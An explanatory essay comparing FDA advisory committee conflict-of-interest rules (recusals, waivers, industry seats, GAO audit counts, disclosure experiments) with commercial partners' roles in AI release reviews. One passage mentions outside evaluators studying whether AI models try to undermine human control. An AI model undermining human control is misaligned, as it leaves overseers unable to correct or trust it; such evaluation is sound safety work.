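# What Drug Advisory Committee Conflict Rules Suggest for Commercial Partners on AI Safety Reviews

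## Drug advisory committees and AI release reviews: who sits and what they decide

Before releasing a new model, an AI company usually conducts a release review, which examines the model for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies that have invested in the developer, or that host or sell its models, sometimes take part in the review, and they stand to earn money once the model is released. AI governance has few settled rules on whether a company that profits from a release should help decide if it is safe. Drug regulators have dealt with a similar question for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States, takes advice from outside experts, some of whom have financial ties to drug companies.

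The FDA gets this advice from advisory committees, panels of outside experts that meet in public and often vote. It has more than 30 of them, on subjects from vaccines to tobacco. According to the FDA, a committee ordinarily has nine standing members, including a chairperson who runs the meeting and keeps the presentations balanced. The agency can add temporary members for a single meeting. The head of the division reviewing a drug usually decides whether to call a committee.

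### One committee meeting

The Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee, which advises on cancer drugs, met in Silver Spring, Maryland, on 30 April 2026. It was the committee's first meeting since July 2025, according to BioSpace's *Two AstraZeneca drugs to be scrutinized in first FDA cancer advisory panel*. AstraZeneca was the sponsor (the company whose drug is under review) for both drugs on the agenda. About 1,850 people attended.

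Nine people voted in each session, and the FDA's *Meeting Roster* (2026) lists them with their employers. Three were standing members, all cancer specialists at university or teaching hospitals. The other six were temporary members whom the FDA had brought in for the meeting. In the morning, these were two statisticians, three cancer doctors with government or university posts, and a patient representative. AstraZeneca had no seat, but a senior vice president of Bayer, another drug company, sat with the committee as its nonvoting industry representative.

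Members had read briefing papers from the FDA and AstraZeneca before the meeting. An FDA official opened the morning by reading a conflict of interest statement into the record. The FDA's *Agenda* (2026) then scheduled 30 minutes for members of the public, 45 for the sponsor, 45 for the FDA's own reviewers, and just under 90 for questions, discussion and the vote. *Participate In FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, a guide from NCATS, a US government research centre, suggests that most meetings have the same parts, though the order varies.

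AstraZeneca described the disease and the need for new treatments, then presented its trial's results on benefit and safety. Three of its five morning speakers were employees, and the other two were professors at outside cancer centres. Its afternoon speakers included the chair of oncology at the Mayo Clinic, and a Mayo Clinic statistician was one of the voters. This overlap is no sign of impropriety, but cancer research is a small field, and the doctors who know a drug best often work alongside the people who tested it.

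In the morning the committee considered camizestrant, a tablet for a common type of advanced breast cancer. AstraZeneca's trial tested whether patients do better if doctors switch them to it as soon as a blood test finds a mutation that makes the tumour resist treatment, before scans show growth. The FDA asked whether the trial had demonstrated a clinically meaningful benefit. The *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) record three yes votes and six no votes. Members who voted yes cited a delay in the disease's progress, which might postpone chemotherapy. Those who voted no said the trial had shown no gain in overall survival and had not settled whether switching early is better than waiting. In the afternoon the committee considered whether the benefit of adding AstraZeneca's capivasertib to an existing prostate cancer treatment outweighed the risk.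 Seven members voted yes, one voted no, and one abstained, weighing the statistical result against concerns about monitoring patients' safety in ordinary practice.

Neither vote was legally binding, because the FDA makes the decision. On 4 September 2026 the FDA (2026) approved camizestrant despite the vote. It used its accelerated procedure, which allows early approval of drugs for serious conditions on indirect evidence of benefit. The agency acknowledged that nobody had yet confirmed whether switching early helps patients in a meaningful way, which had been one of the majority's main doubts, and it ordered further trials. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies in which the FDA went against its committees on three of seven occasions that year. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend.

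### The terms of the conflict rules

The comparison with AI uses terms from the FDA's conflict rules throughout. The definitions below follow *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

A financial conflict of interest is a financial interest, held by the member or close family such as a spouse or child, that the committee's work could affect. Shares in the sponsor are the clearest example, and a research grant or contract can also count. An appearance issue is a relationship that is not legally a financial conflict but could lead a reasonable person to doubt the member's impartiality, such as close ties to someone at the sponsor.

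Recusal excludes a member from a matter, by either the member's choice or the agency's decision. A waiver is written permission for a member with a financial conflict to take part anyway, on grounds set out in federal law. An appearance authorization is the equivalent for a member with an appearance issue.

An industry representative is a committee member who speaks for industry in general, has no vote and is exempt from the conflict rules. The Bayer executive held that position in April. The exemption makes sense only because the representative cannot vote and everyone in the room knows whom they speak for.

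### What a release review examines

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, details its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

For each area, the company first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly widens an existing route to such harm, for instance by giving a novice with basic technical training real help in making a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route. Finally, staff test the model against the thresholds and judge its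 safeguards. A High model must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model must have them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become the first to reach Critical, for its hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

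Tests can establish much of what a model is able to do. Deciding whether its safeguards are good enough depends much more on judgement, just as nine specialists could review the same breast cancer trial and split three to six. A financial interest has the most opportunity to influence the decision about safeguards.

### Four kinds of review body

A review body is the group that carries out a release review and advises on, delays or blocks deployment. The four kinds that matter here differ in who sits on them and how much power they have.

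An internal advisory group consists of the developer's own staff. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company. According to OpenAI's summary of the framework, the group reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and can recommend approving the release, further testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. Its role resembles that of an FDA committee, except that the people it advises also want to sell the product.

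A committee of the company's board, made up of directors, sits above management and can have the power to block a release. OpenAI first set up its Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations. In September 2024 the company gave the committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). When OpenAI reorganised its business a year later, Delaware's attorney general obtained stronger terms in exchange for not objecting. Under these terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September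 2026 (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026).

The Delaware terms also require directors of OpenAI's business to consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions, not the financial interests of stockholders. This limits the reasons they may act on, but not who may be a director. The FDA's rules instead screen people for their interests before the meeting, because nobody can check afterwards what motivated a vote.

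A joint board, such as the one OpenAI and Microsoft have had, includes people from the developer and from a commercial partner. The agreement between the two companies determines whether the board can block a release or only advise on it, and how the partner's interest affects the outcome. If every release needs the consent of both sides, the partner can stop a model but cannot get one released on its own, so its veto does little harm when it is eager for the release. If a majority decides, the partner's votes can get a release approved over the objections of the developer's own safety staff.

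An FDA advisory committee is an outside panel, meaning that its members work for neither the developer nor its partners. AI has no close equivalent yet, but in November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and the protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. One of the four, the safety research group Apollo Research, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, and that it has secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Another, Transluce, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has agreed to a six-week pilot in which it will assess OpenAI's own tests and give its findings to the company and the public.

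The evaluators investigate and report, and their influence depends on publication and on the company's willingness to listen. Two months earlier, Apollo Research's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

### Commercial partners and what they gain

A commercial partner is an outside company that gains from a model's release. An investor owns part of the developer or has a right to part of its profits. The investor gains when the developer's value rises, and a successful release helps raise that value.

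A cloud provider rents out the computers on which developers train and run their models. It earns fees for training even if a model is never released, but it may earn more from customers' daily use, which starts at release. A provider that hosts several developers' models will earn something whichever developer releases first.

A reseller buys access to the model and sells it on, often inside its own product, and keeps the margin. A large customer uses the model in its own work, such as writing software or answering clients' questions. It gains from cheaper or better work, but is also among the first harmed if the model misbehaves.

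Suppose a review body delays a model by three months. The investor loses little cash at once, but its stake may drop in value if a rival releases first. The cloud provider loses three months of usage fees, though it may be able to rent the same computers to someone else. The reseller keeps selling the older model and risks losing buyers. The large customer keeps its present tools and may hardly notice. Because their interests in a quick release differ so widely, a rule that treated all partners alike would be too strict for some or too lax for others. The roles also overlap. Microsoft has been an investor in OpenAI, its cloud provider and a reseller of its models at the same time.

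### Why drug committees are a useful comparison

Drug advisory committees leave a public record, which AI review bodies mostly lack. Federal statutes and regulations set out when a member must step aside, although the FDA still has not finished guidance that Congress required more than 13 years ago. The agency publishes who sits on a committee and where they work. Members vote on a written question and state their votes for a public transcript. This record has allowed researchers to check whether members' financial ties are related to their votes over many years.

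People outside the AI companies cannot check who sits on release reviews or what each member decided. OpenAI describes its internal advisory group by function and does not publish a tally of how members judged each model. It can even be unclear whether a team exists. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that the team remained and that research leaders for each area of risk all reported to the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Such a dispute would be very unlikely over an FDA committee because its roster is public.

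Drug advisory committees and AI release reviews differ in ways that limit the comparison. A drug committee member serves as an individual and advises a public agency that sells nothing. A commercial partner's delegate represents a company with its own stake (an institutional interest) and may have a say in the decision itself. Drug committees mainly use evidence from completed trials to judge whether a medicine helps the patients who take it more than it harms them, while release reviews must judge rare and very large dangers to people who may never use the model.

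## How the FDA decides who must step aside: disclosure, recusal and waivers

Before a committee meets, every member who might vote must disclose their financial interests to the FDA. Most members work at universities, hospitals or clinics, and the FDA usually appoints them as special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. A professor who advises the agency for two days under this status is subject to the same criminal conflict-of-interest law as a full-time official.

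### From the disclosure form to the meeting

A pain specialist invited to an FDA meeting on a new injection must fill in a confidential form listing current financial interests related to the topic, such as shares, bonds, retirement plans, consulting work, contracts and research grants. The form also covers the interests of a spouse, a dependent child and any general business partner, and asks about relationships that could make the specialist appear biased. The specialist must report paid speaking, writing and expert witness work from the past 12 months, but GAO found that the form sets no period for other past relationships. A doctor whose consulting contract with the sponsor ended three years ago therefore has to guess whether to report it.

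For drug committees, staff in the FDA's Office of Ethics and Integrity read the forms. If they find a financial conflict or an appearance issue, they consult the drug centre staff who planned the meeting and know what expertise it needs. Together they decide whether to recuse the specialist or seek permission for them to take part. Seeking permission requires further approval, which a separate oversight office arranges. Recusal is simpler, and the agency may or may not look for a replacement.

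The process depends on the member's honesty and memory. Officials told GAO that they do not check the forms against other sources because they consider those sources unreliable or not directly relevant. This is hard to defend, because the federal Open Payments database lists what drug companies pay individual doctors. The database has errors, but it could at least prompt officials to ask about a consulting fee that a member had left out.

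### The three legal tests

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law, bars government employees from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, minor child, business partner or employer. A committee member who owns shares in the sponsor therefore breaks the law by taking part, unless an exemption applies or the FDA grants a waiver.

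Federal ethics regulations exempt small holdings. A member can keep up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in a company that is a party to the matter, such as the sponsor. The limit is $25,000 in total if the only affected holdings are in companies that are not parties, such as the sponsor's competitors. Above these amounts, the FDA can grant either of two kinds of waiver, each with its own test.

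Under section 208(b)(1), the FDA must find that the member's interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of the member's service. This finding depends on the size of the interest, not on the agency's need for the member, so a large enough holding should fail however rare the member's knowledge is.

To grant a waiver under section 208(b)(3), the FDA must find that its need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. This waiver is available only to special government employees on committees covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that requires federal advisory panels to be independent and open to the public. It can admit people whom the size test would keep out. For example, if only a handful of statisticians understand an unusual trial design, the FDA could seat one of them despite a holding large enough to raise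 concern.

A federal regulation, 5 C.F.R. 2635.502, covers appearance issues. It allows the FDA to authorize a member to take part only if the value of their participation to the government outweighs the risk that reasonable people will doubt the integrity of the agency's work. Officials do not have to decide whether the member is biased.

The tests for waivers and authorizations contain no dollar figures, so their strictness depends on the officials who apply them, and those officials work for the agency that wants the member to serve. Finding a substitute takes time and may fail, while the harm from a slightly biased adviser is hard to see. The FDA therefore has a constant incentive to judge its need as great and the conflict as small. Published criteria would help restrain the agency.

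### One waiver, worked through

In January 2025 the Anesthetic and Analgesic Drug Products Advisory Committee considered an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc in the lower back. One member owned shares worth a combined $25,000 to $50,000 in two of the sponsor's competitors, which exceeded the $25,000 exemption limit.

The FDA granted a waiver on grounds that matched both tests. It found that the committee needed the member's expertise in the interest of public health, and that the holding was too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the member's service. The agency noted that the two investments together came to less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

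If the shares were worth $25,000, the member had more than $500,000 in such investments, and if they were worth $50,000, more than $1 million. If approval of the new injection had cut the competitors' share prices by a tenth, the member would have lost between $2,500 and $5,000, or less than half a percent of the portfolio. Few people would risk their reputation in a public meeting over that amount.

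The percentage is still an odd measure, because it allows a wealthy member to hold more than a less wealthy one. A $50,000 stake is 2% of a $2.5 million portfolio and 25% of a $200,000 one, though the same fall in the share price costs both members the same amount. The argument for using a percentage is that the poorer member would feel the loss more, but the public may care more about the dollars. The direction of the interest also matters, since shares in the sponsor give a member a reason to vote for the drug and shares in a competitor give a reason to vote against it.

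Federal law requires the FDA to publish the type, nature and size of a waived interest, and its reasons for granting the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. The agency posted this waiver 18 days ahead, and an official announced it at the start of the meeting. Anyone who disagreed with the decision could see who had the conflict and roughly how much money was involved.

### What the 2026 audit counted

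The case comes from the audit GAO published in March 2026, after a Senate committee asked about possible industry influence on the FDA's committees, particularly over opioid painkillers. The auditors examined the 17 meetings that the two committees reviewing opioids held between June 2018 and May 2025. They read agendas and transcripts, used the FDA's annual reports for comparison with other drug committees, and interviewed ten researchers and public interest groups. The FDA had found some inaccuracies in its annual reports, so the auditors cross-checked the figures where they could and judged them reliable enough.

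The FDA sent 496 invitations for the 17 meetings, an average of about 29 per meeting, and 15 of them ended in recusal. The agency granted one waiver, described above, and seven appearance authorizations. GAO called the results comparable to those of other FDA committees. That is fair for most of them, but the cancer drug committee stands out when the counts are converted to rates.

| Drug committees | Meetings | Invitations | Recusals | Waivers |
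|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opioid committees, June 2018 to May 2025 | 17 | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Cancer drug committee, June 2018 to September 2024 | 26 | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |
| All other drug committees, June 2018 to September 2024 | 81 | 1,893 | 66 (3.5%) | 27 (1.4%) |

The cancer committee lost members to recusal at almost three times the opioid committees' rate. It also received 24 of the 51 waivers granted outside the opioid committees, with about a quarter of the invitations. It seems to have received so many waivers because the FDA found more conflicts among cancer specialists, whose field has many companies and trials, and not because the FDA was more lenient towards them. If recusals and waivers together approximate the number of financial conflicts found, the FDA waived 24 of 81 conflicts (30%) on the cancer committee and 27 of 93 (29%) on the other non-opioid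 committees.

The opioid committees look stricter, with one waiver and 15 recusals, but 16 cases are too few to say why. The waiver came after September 2024, when the figures for the other committees end, so the opioid committees had none in the period both sets of figures cover.

Low rates do not prove that members had few ties to industry. The audit counted people the FDA invited who then stayed away because of a possible financial conflict. It could not count people whom staff had already ruled out because of a known problem, or members who left something off the form. A rate of 3% may mean that few pain specialists have ties, or that the agency selects carefully before inviting anyone.

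Appearance authorizations were more common than financial waivers. The FDA granted 123 authorizations agency-wide between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, including 87 to drug committee members, who received 51 financial waivers over nearly the same period. An earlier study cited by GAO counted 201 authorizations at 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014, or about one for every two meetings. The opioid committees had a slightly lower rate, with seven in 17 meetings.

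### How Congress and the FDA changed the rules

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 capped the FDA's waiver rate at 95% of its 2007 level in fiscal year 2008, and lowered the cap by five points a year to 75% in 2012. Two studies found that waivers on drug committees became less frequent over the years to 2011 and 2012, and both linked the decrease since late 2008 to the act. A cap of this kind applies to harmless and serious conflicts alike, so once the agency reaches its limit, it has to turn away the next expert who needs a waiver, whatever the size of the holding.

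In August 2008 the FDA issued guidance with ten steps for deciding whether a member had a financial conflict and whether the need for the member outweighed it. If the disqualifying interests of the member, spouse and minor children totaled more than $50,000, the member would generally not take part, even if the FDA wanted their expertise. Below that limit, staff could consider a waiver.

An earlier draft would have barred members with any financial conflict from voting, but the final version dropped that provision, as the trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote*. Under the draft, a committee could have heard a conflicted expert without counting the expert's vote. Without that option, the FDA must either exclude a conflicted voting member or grant a waiver that lets the member participate and vote like any other.

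The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 removed the cap and required the FDA to issue guidance on how it reviews disclosed interests that fall short of a disqualifying conflict under section 208. FDA (2012) announced separate guidance on how it would publish members' interests and waivers, and the version now in force dates from 2014. That guidance covers what the public learns after a decision but does not explain how officials reach one.

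In 2019 the FDA withdrew the ten-step guidance, intending to update it to reflect the 2012 act and other policy changes. By March 2026 it had not published a replacement. Al-Faruque (2026), in *GAO calls on FDA to finalize guidance on adcomm COI*, wrote that the agency had not yet drafted one, but officials had told the auditors in July 2025 that a draft was under internal review. They gave no publication date.

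GAO recommended that the FDA set a timetable for the guidance and, in the meantime, post the criteria its staff already use. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, agreed and said it would post milestones on its website. The FDA's leadership has since changed. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, restored the routine use of advisory committees, and that the agency promised to announce policy through formal guidance instead of social media posts. On 30 September, FDA (2026) opened a national search for new committee members in fields from cancer to medical devices. All the new members will need screening, which makes publishing the criteria more urgent.

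### Where the system breaks

The public can see the FDA's decisions on financial conflicts but not the criteria it currently uses. The January 2025 shareholding would have fallen under the old $50,000 ceiling, and staff may still use that figure informally, but a single case cannot show whether they do. Someone who objects to a waiver can argue about the member's shares, but has no published standard to hold the FDA to.

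The FDA's website carries draft guidance from 2016 on appearance issues. It describes what can raise one, including some relationships more than a year old, and what officials consider before they authorize a member to participate. But the FDA does not disclose which members received an authorization. Officials told GAO that ethics regulations generally keep the information on members' disclosure forms confidential, while a separate rule requires them to release waivers. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the more common form of permission. For example, a member who is a close friend of the sponsor's chief scientist may vote without the public learning of the friendship, although a waiver for a member with $30,000 of a competitor's shares would be posted online.

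A meeting on peptides in July 2026 showed how much the missing information matters. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and clinics sell several of them as injections for healing injuries or building muscle, with little evidence that they work. The Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee had to advise whether pharmacies that mix medicines to order should be allowed to use seven of them. ABC News reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026) that more than half a dozen of the panelists ran clinics, online businesses or pharmacies specialising in peptides. Earlier committees, drawn mostly from universities, had voted against a series of peptides. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *The (Pep)Tides Turn*, its account of the meeting, that eight of the committee's 14 members were recent appointees.

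FDA officials had raised concerns internally about these conflicts before the meeting, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA's scientists recommended against all seven peptides, but the committee backed six. McDermott's *PCAC backs majority of peptides in two-day public meeting* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the vote on three as eight to six with one abstention. These totals alone don't establish whether the members with businesses changed the outcome.

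The documents on the FDA's *July 23-24, 2026* (2026) meeting page include the agenda, briefing papers and roster, but no waiver. The agency may have posted one elsewhere or decided that none was necessary. A waiver may be unnecessary because of an exemption in the ethics regulations that lets committee members take part despite a conflict arising from their outside job, if the matter is general and affects their employer only as one of a class. A list of ingredients open to every compounding pharmacy might qualify. But the exemption does not cover shares in the employer, so it would not obviously protect a doctor who owns the clinic.

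The final roster, FDA's *Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee (PCAC) Meeting* (2026), limited Haleem Mohammed, chief medical officer of a chain of clinics that sells peptide injections, to five of the seven substances, and a professor at the MD Anderson Cancer Center to a different five. The roster gives no reasons, so a reader cannot tell a recusal from a scheduling problem. The reason could matter because emideltide, one of the two substances on which Mohammed did not vote, was the only one the committee rejected, by seven votes to six with one abstention. One more vote in favour would have produced a tie.

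Screening members for each meeting also does little to control who gets onto the committee. The health secretary and the FDA commissioner can appoint members directly, and the auditors did not examine appointments. Al-Faruque reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed members of vaccine committees after repeatedly saying that members' past ties to drug companies created serious conflicts on advisory committees. Kennedy also favours easier access to peptides. A published standard would let outsiders check whether officials apply the same test to a vaccine researcher with an old consulting contract and to a doctor who sells the product under discussion.

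A patient or consumer representative with no shares or fees to declare may still belong to a charity that depends on drug company donations. Millman (2026), in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups*, summarises a study that found such links to be frequent and says that the FDA's efforts to curb industry influence have focused less on them. At some meetings, more than half of these representatives had such links, according to RAPS's *Patient, consumer reps at FDA adcomms increasingly hold ties to pharma-backed advocacy groups*. This does not establish whether the links influence votes, but a form that asks mainly about a person's own money is poorly suited to finding them.

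The agency can also avoid the committee rules. In 2025 it held five meetings of what it calls expert panels, round-table discussions at which outside scientists review evidence and recommend regulatory action. FDA officials told GAO that these panels are different from advisory committees and are not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. GAO did not review the panels, so its counts of recusals and waivers exclude them, although outsiders with financial interests might influence the agency there too. The public may see little difference between the two, since both bring scientists together to advise the FDA. Strict conflict rules for advisory committees lose much of their value if officials can take the same questions to expert panels.

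### Whether disclosure corrects biased advice

Once the FDA grants a waiver, the main remaining protection is disclosure. An official announces the conflict, and everyone who hears the member's opinion is supposed to allow for it. The rules for guest speakers rely even more on disclosure, since a speaker with a conflict can take part without a waiver. Psychologists have tested whether people make the right allowance, with discouraging results.

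In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers, acting as advisers, could study the jar more closely and suggest a figure. The researchers paid the guessers for accuracy. They paid some advisers based on how accurate the guesser's answer was, and others based on how high it was. Some guessers learned how their adviser was paid.

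Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser did not know about the arrangement and about $24 when the guesser did, so disclosure made the advice worse. Guessers who knew of the conflict ended about $6 below the suggestion instead of about $3, but this extra discount did not fully offset the roughly $4 increase in the suggestions. These guessers earned less than those who did not know, and their advisers earned more.

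The researchers offered two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect others to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel freer to pursue their own interest because the other person has received fair warning. A committee member with a waiver could reason similarly, perhaps without noticing. The FDA has approved the member's participation and an official has announced the shareholding, so the member may feel that the conflict has been dealt with.

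In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found a different problem. People trusted advisers less after the advisers disclosed a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it would look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. The FDA's procedure is better on both counts than a doctor telling a patient about a consulting fee, because an official reads the statement and the agency makes its decision later, away from the member.

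These experiments used volunteers, small sums and strangers who had no reputation to protect. An FDA committee member speaks in public to other specialists who can challenge a weak argument. The agency's own reviewers have studied the data for months, so they are much better placed to discount biased advice than a volunteer looking at a jar of coins. But their knowledge helps only if the agency listens to them. PBS News' *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access* (October 2026) reported that most of the FDA's scientific staff had opposed the plan to ease access to peptides and had had limited input in drafting it.

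A later experiment, reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), showed more benefit from disclosure. Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who knew they would have to disclose it turned it down more often and gave less biased advice. Publishing waivers may have a similar effect on FDA committees, since a member who does not want a shareholding listed on a government website can sell the shares before the meeting. Appearance authorizations create no such incentive because the FDA keeps them private.

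## Taking part without a vote: industry representatives, speakers and graded roles

People with financial ties to drug companies can also take part in FDA meetings without voting. An industry representative sits with the committee, guest speakers present research at the agency's invitation, and members of the public testify at an open hearing before the vote. The FDA screens these people much less than it screens voting members, and does not screen public speakers at all. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, makes finer distinctions, allowing experts different tasks depending on the kind of tie they have.

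### The seat for industry

The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 required an industry representative on newly formed committees. The FDA also added representatives to its existing drug and biologics committees, which the act did not cover, "to keep within the spirit" of the act, Pink Sheet reported. This mattered in 2025 because the FDA could remove the seats it had added by choice.

Under *21 C.F.R. Subpart E—Members of Advisory Committees*, industry normally picks its own representative. The FDA publishes a notice, and industry organisations have 30 days to say they want to take part in the selection. The agency sends each interested organisation a list of all of them, and they then have 60 days to agree on one person. If they fail, the commissioner chooses. Candidates need no technical expertise in the committee's subject.

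The rule on what the representative may do (FindLaw's version, current to January 2025) grants the same rights as any other member, with some exceptions. The representative can question the sponsor and join the discussion, but can vote only on procedural matters, such as the minutes or future meeting dates. The representative can see trade secrets only if appointed as a special government employee, which is a sensible limit because the representative may work for one of the sponsor's competitors. The representative also cannot give a presentation at the committee's hearing, and must avoid "unseemly advocacy" and undue influence over the other members.

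The industry representative is supposed to speak for the whole industry, not for one company. A representative whose employer sells the leading treatment for the disease that the new drug would treat must tell the committee, but may stay and discuss the matter in general terms without arguing the employer's position. This limit is hard to enforce, because a general remark about weak trial design can hurt a competitor as much as an open attack. The 1997 act appears stricter than the regulation, since it calls for a representative who is not directly affected by the matter before the committee.

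The regulation exempts industry representatives from the conflict rules because of their role and because they have no vote. It treats their financial interests as "too remote and inconsequential" to matter, which is a poor description of an executive's salary and shares. A better justification is that the committee wants to hear industry's side.

This reasoning does not depend on the lack of a vote. The same regulations exempt people who represent labour, industry or consumers on the FDA's policy committees, and those people do vote. Policy committees are meant to bring together diverse interests, and their members need no technical expertise. A drug committee's vote is supposed to be a scientific judgement, and the public tally counts each vote equally, so a vote from an openly partial member would make the result harder to interpret.

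The industry seat is the FDA role closest to that of a commercial partner on an AI review body, and it resembles the observer seats that some investors have had at AI companies. Unlike a partner's delegate, however, the industry representative speaks for a whole industry, including the sponsor's competitors.

### The 2025 plan to remove industry representatives

In April 2025, then FDA commissioner Martin Makary announced that the agency would restrict employees of the companies it regulates from serving as committee members, where the law allowed. The FDA said in its press release that it aimed to reduce perceived industry influence and raise public trust. Makary called the presence of industry employees a "cozy relationship" and said corporate interests had unduly influenced the agency in the past. In an interview reported by BioPharma Dive, he said he was "shocked" to learn that drug company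 employees sat on the committees, and promised to replace them with patients and family caregivers where possible.

The policy had wide exceptions. Company employees could still attend meetings, present their views, and hold seats required by statute. The FDA could also appoint a company employee in rare cases where nobody else had the necessary expertise.

The main objection was that the change would achieve little. Pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* predicted a muted effect because the law required most of the industry seats and their holders had no vote. BioCentury's editorial *Advisory panels need to be reformed — but not by barring industry voices* (2025) called the policy more symbolic than practical and warned that it could further erode public trust. The worry about trust is reasonable, since telling the public that industry sat on the committees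 without explaining that its representatives could not vote makes the committees sound more compromised than they were.

How many seats the FDA could remove depends on how one reads the 1997 act. The pharmaphorum article treats the act as requiring a representative on every panel. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*, Genevieve Kanter, a University of Southern California researcher who studies conflicts of interest, said that people had interpreted the act as covering only new committees. She guessed that the FDA might remove representatives from committees that existed before 1997. The FDA's own explanation when it first added the seats supports this narrower reading.

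Industry seats had not disappeared by late 2026. The FDA's *Meeting of the Pediatric Advisory Committee* (2025), a November roster, lists an industry representative, and the Bayer executive sat with the cancer committee in April 2026. Symbols for industry representatives or their alternates still appear in draft rosters for two later meetings, the FDA's *193rd Meeting of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2026) in June and its *78th Meeting of the Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee* (2026) in July.

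The FDA has nevertheless put the policy into an August 2026 Federal Register notice, which bars company employees from selection for the committee concerned unless a statute requires an industry representative. Even then, the commissioner or a deputy decides case by case whether to invite the representative to a meeting. This may matter more than the original announcement, because a committee could keep its industry seat without its representative being invited to meetings. The commissioner also keeps changing. Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner in September, and by 1 December Sara Brenner had the post, according to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

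Replacing industry representatives with patients would not necessarily reduce industry influence. In the study that Millman summarises, Kanter and a colleague reviewed nearly 240 voting meetings of 12 FDA committees between 2013 and 2022. In nearly 40% of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative had active ties to an advocacy group funded by drugmakers. In 11%, the group's funders included the company whose product was under review. At 89% of the nervous system drugs committee's meetings, a consumer representative had ties to an industry-funded group. The representatives often did not disclose these ties, and the FDA has no procedure for making them public. Unlike the industry representative, a patient representative may vote, as one did on camizestrant. Makary's plan could therefore replace a nonvoting representative who is openly partial with a voting one whose industry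 ties are not public.

### Guest speakers and the public hearing

The FDA invites guest speakers for their special knowledge, for example to explain a disease or present a study. As a condition of the invitation, speakers must disclose the same types of interest as members. If staff find a conflict, they can withdraw the invitation. If they still let the speaker take part, the speaker must acknowledge the interest aloud, at the start of the meeting or before the presentation, so that it goes into the transcript.

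GAO found 22 guest speakers at the 17 opioid meetings it audited, and 15 of them made disclosure statements. Some reported consulting fees from drug companies, and others had advised organisations whose data were used in studies that the FDA had ordered. The count does not show whether the other seven had anything to disclose. The FDA publishes how many invited members withdraw but does not do so for speakers. Its staff manual on guest speakers contains no criteria for deciding whether a speaker has a conflict, and the manual was not on the FDA's committee website as of January 2026. The agency planned to publish an updated disclosure form in late 2025 but had not done so by March 2026.

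At the open public hearing, the FDA asks speakers to consider disclosing their interests, but they can refuse. GAO counted 137 presentations by public speakers at the 17 meetings, and 28 of them, about one in five, included no disclosure statement. In the other 109, most speakers said they had no related financial interests.

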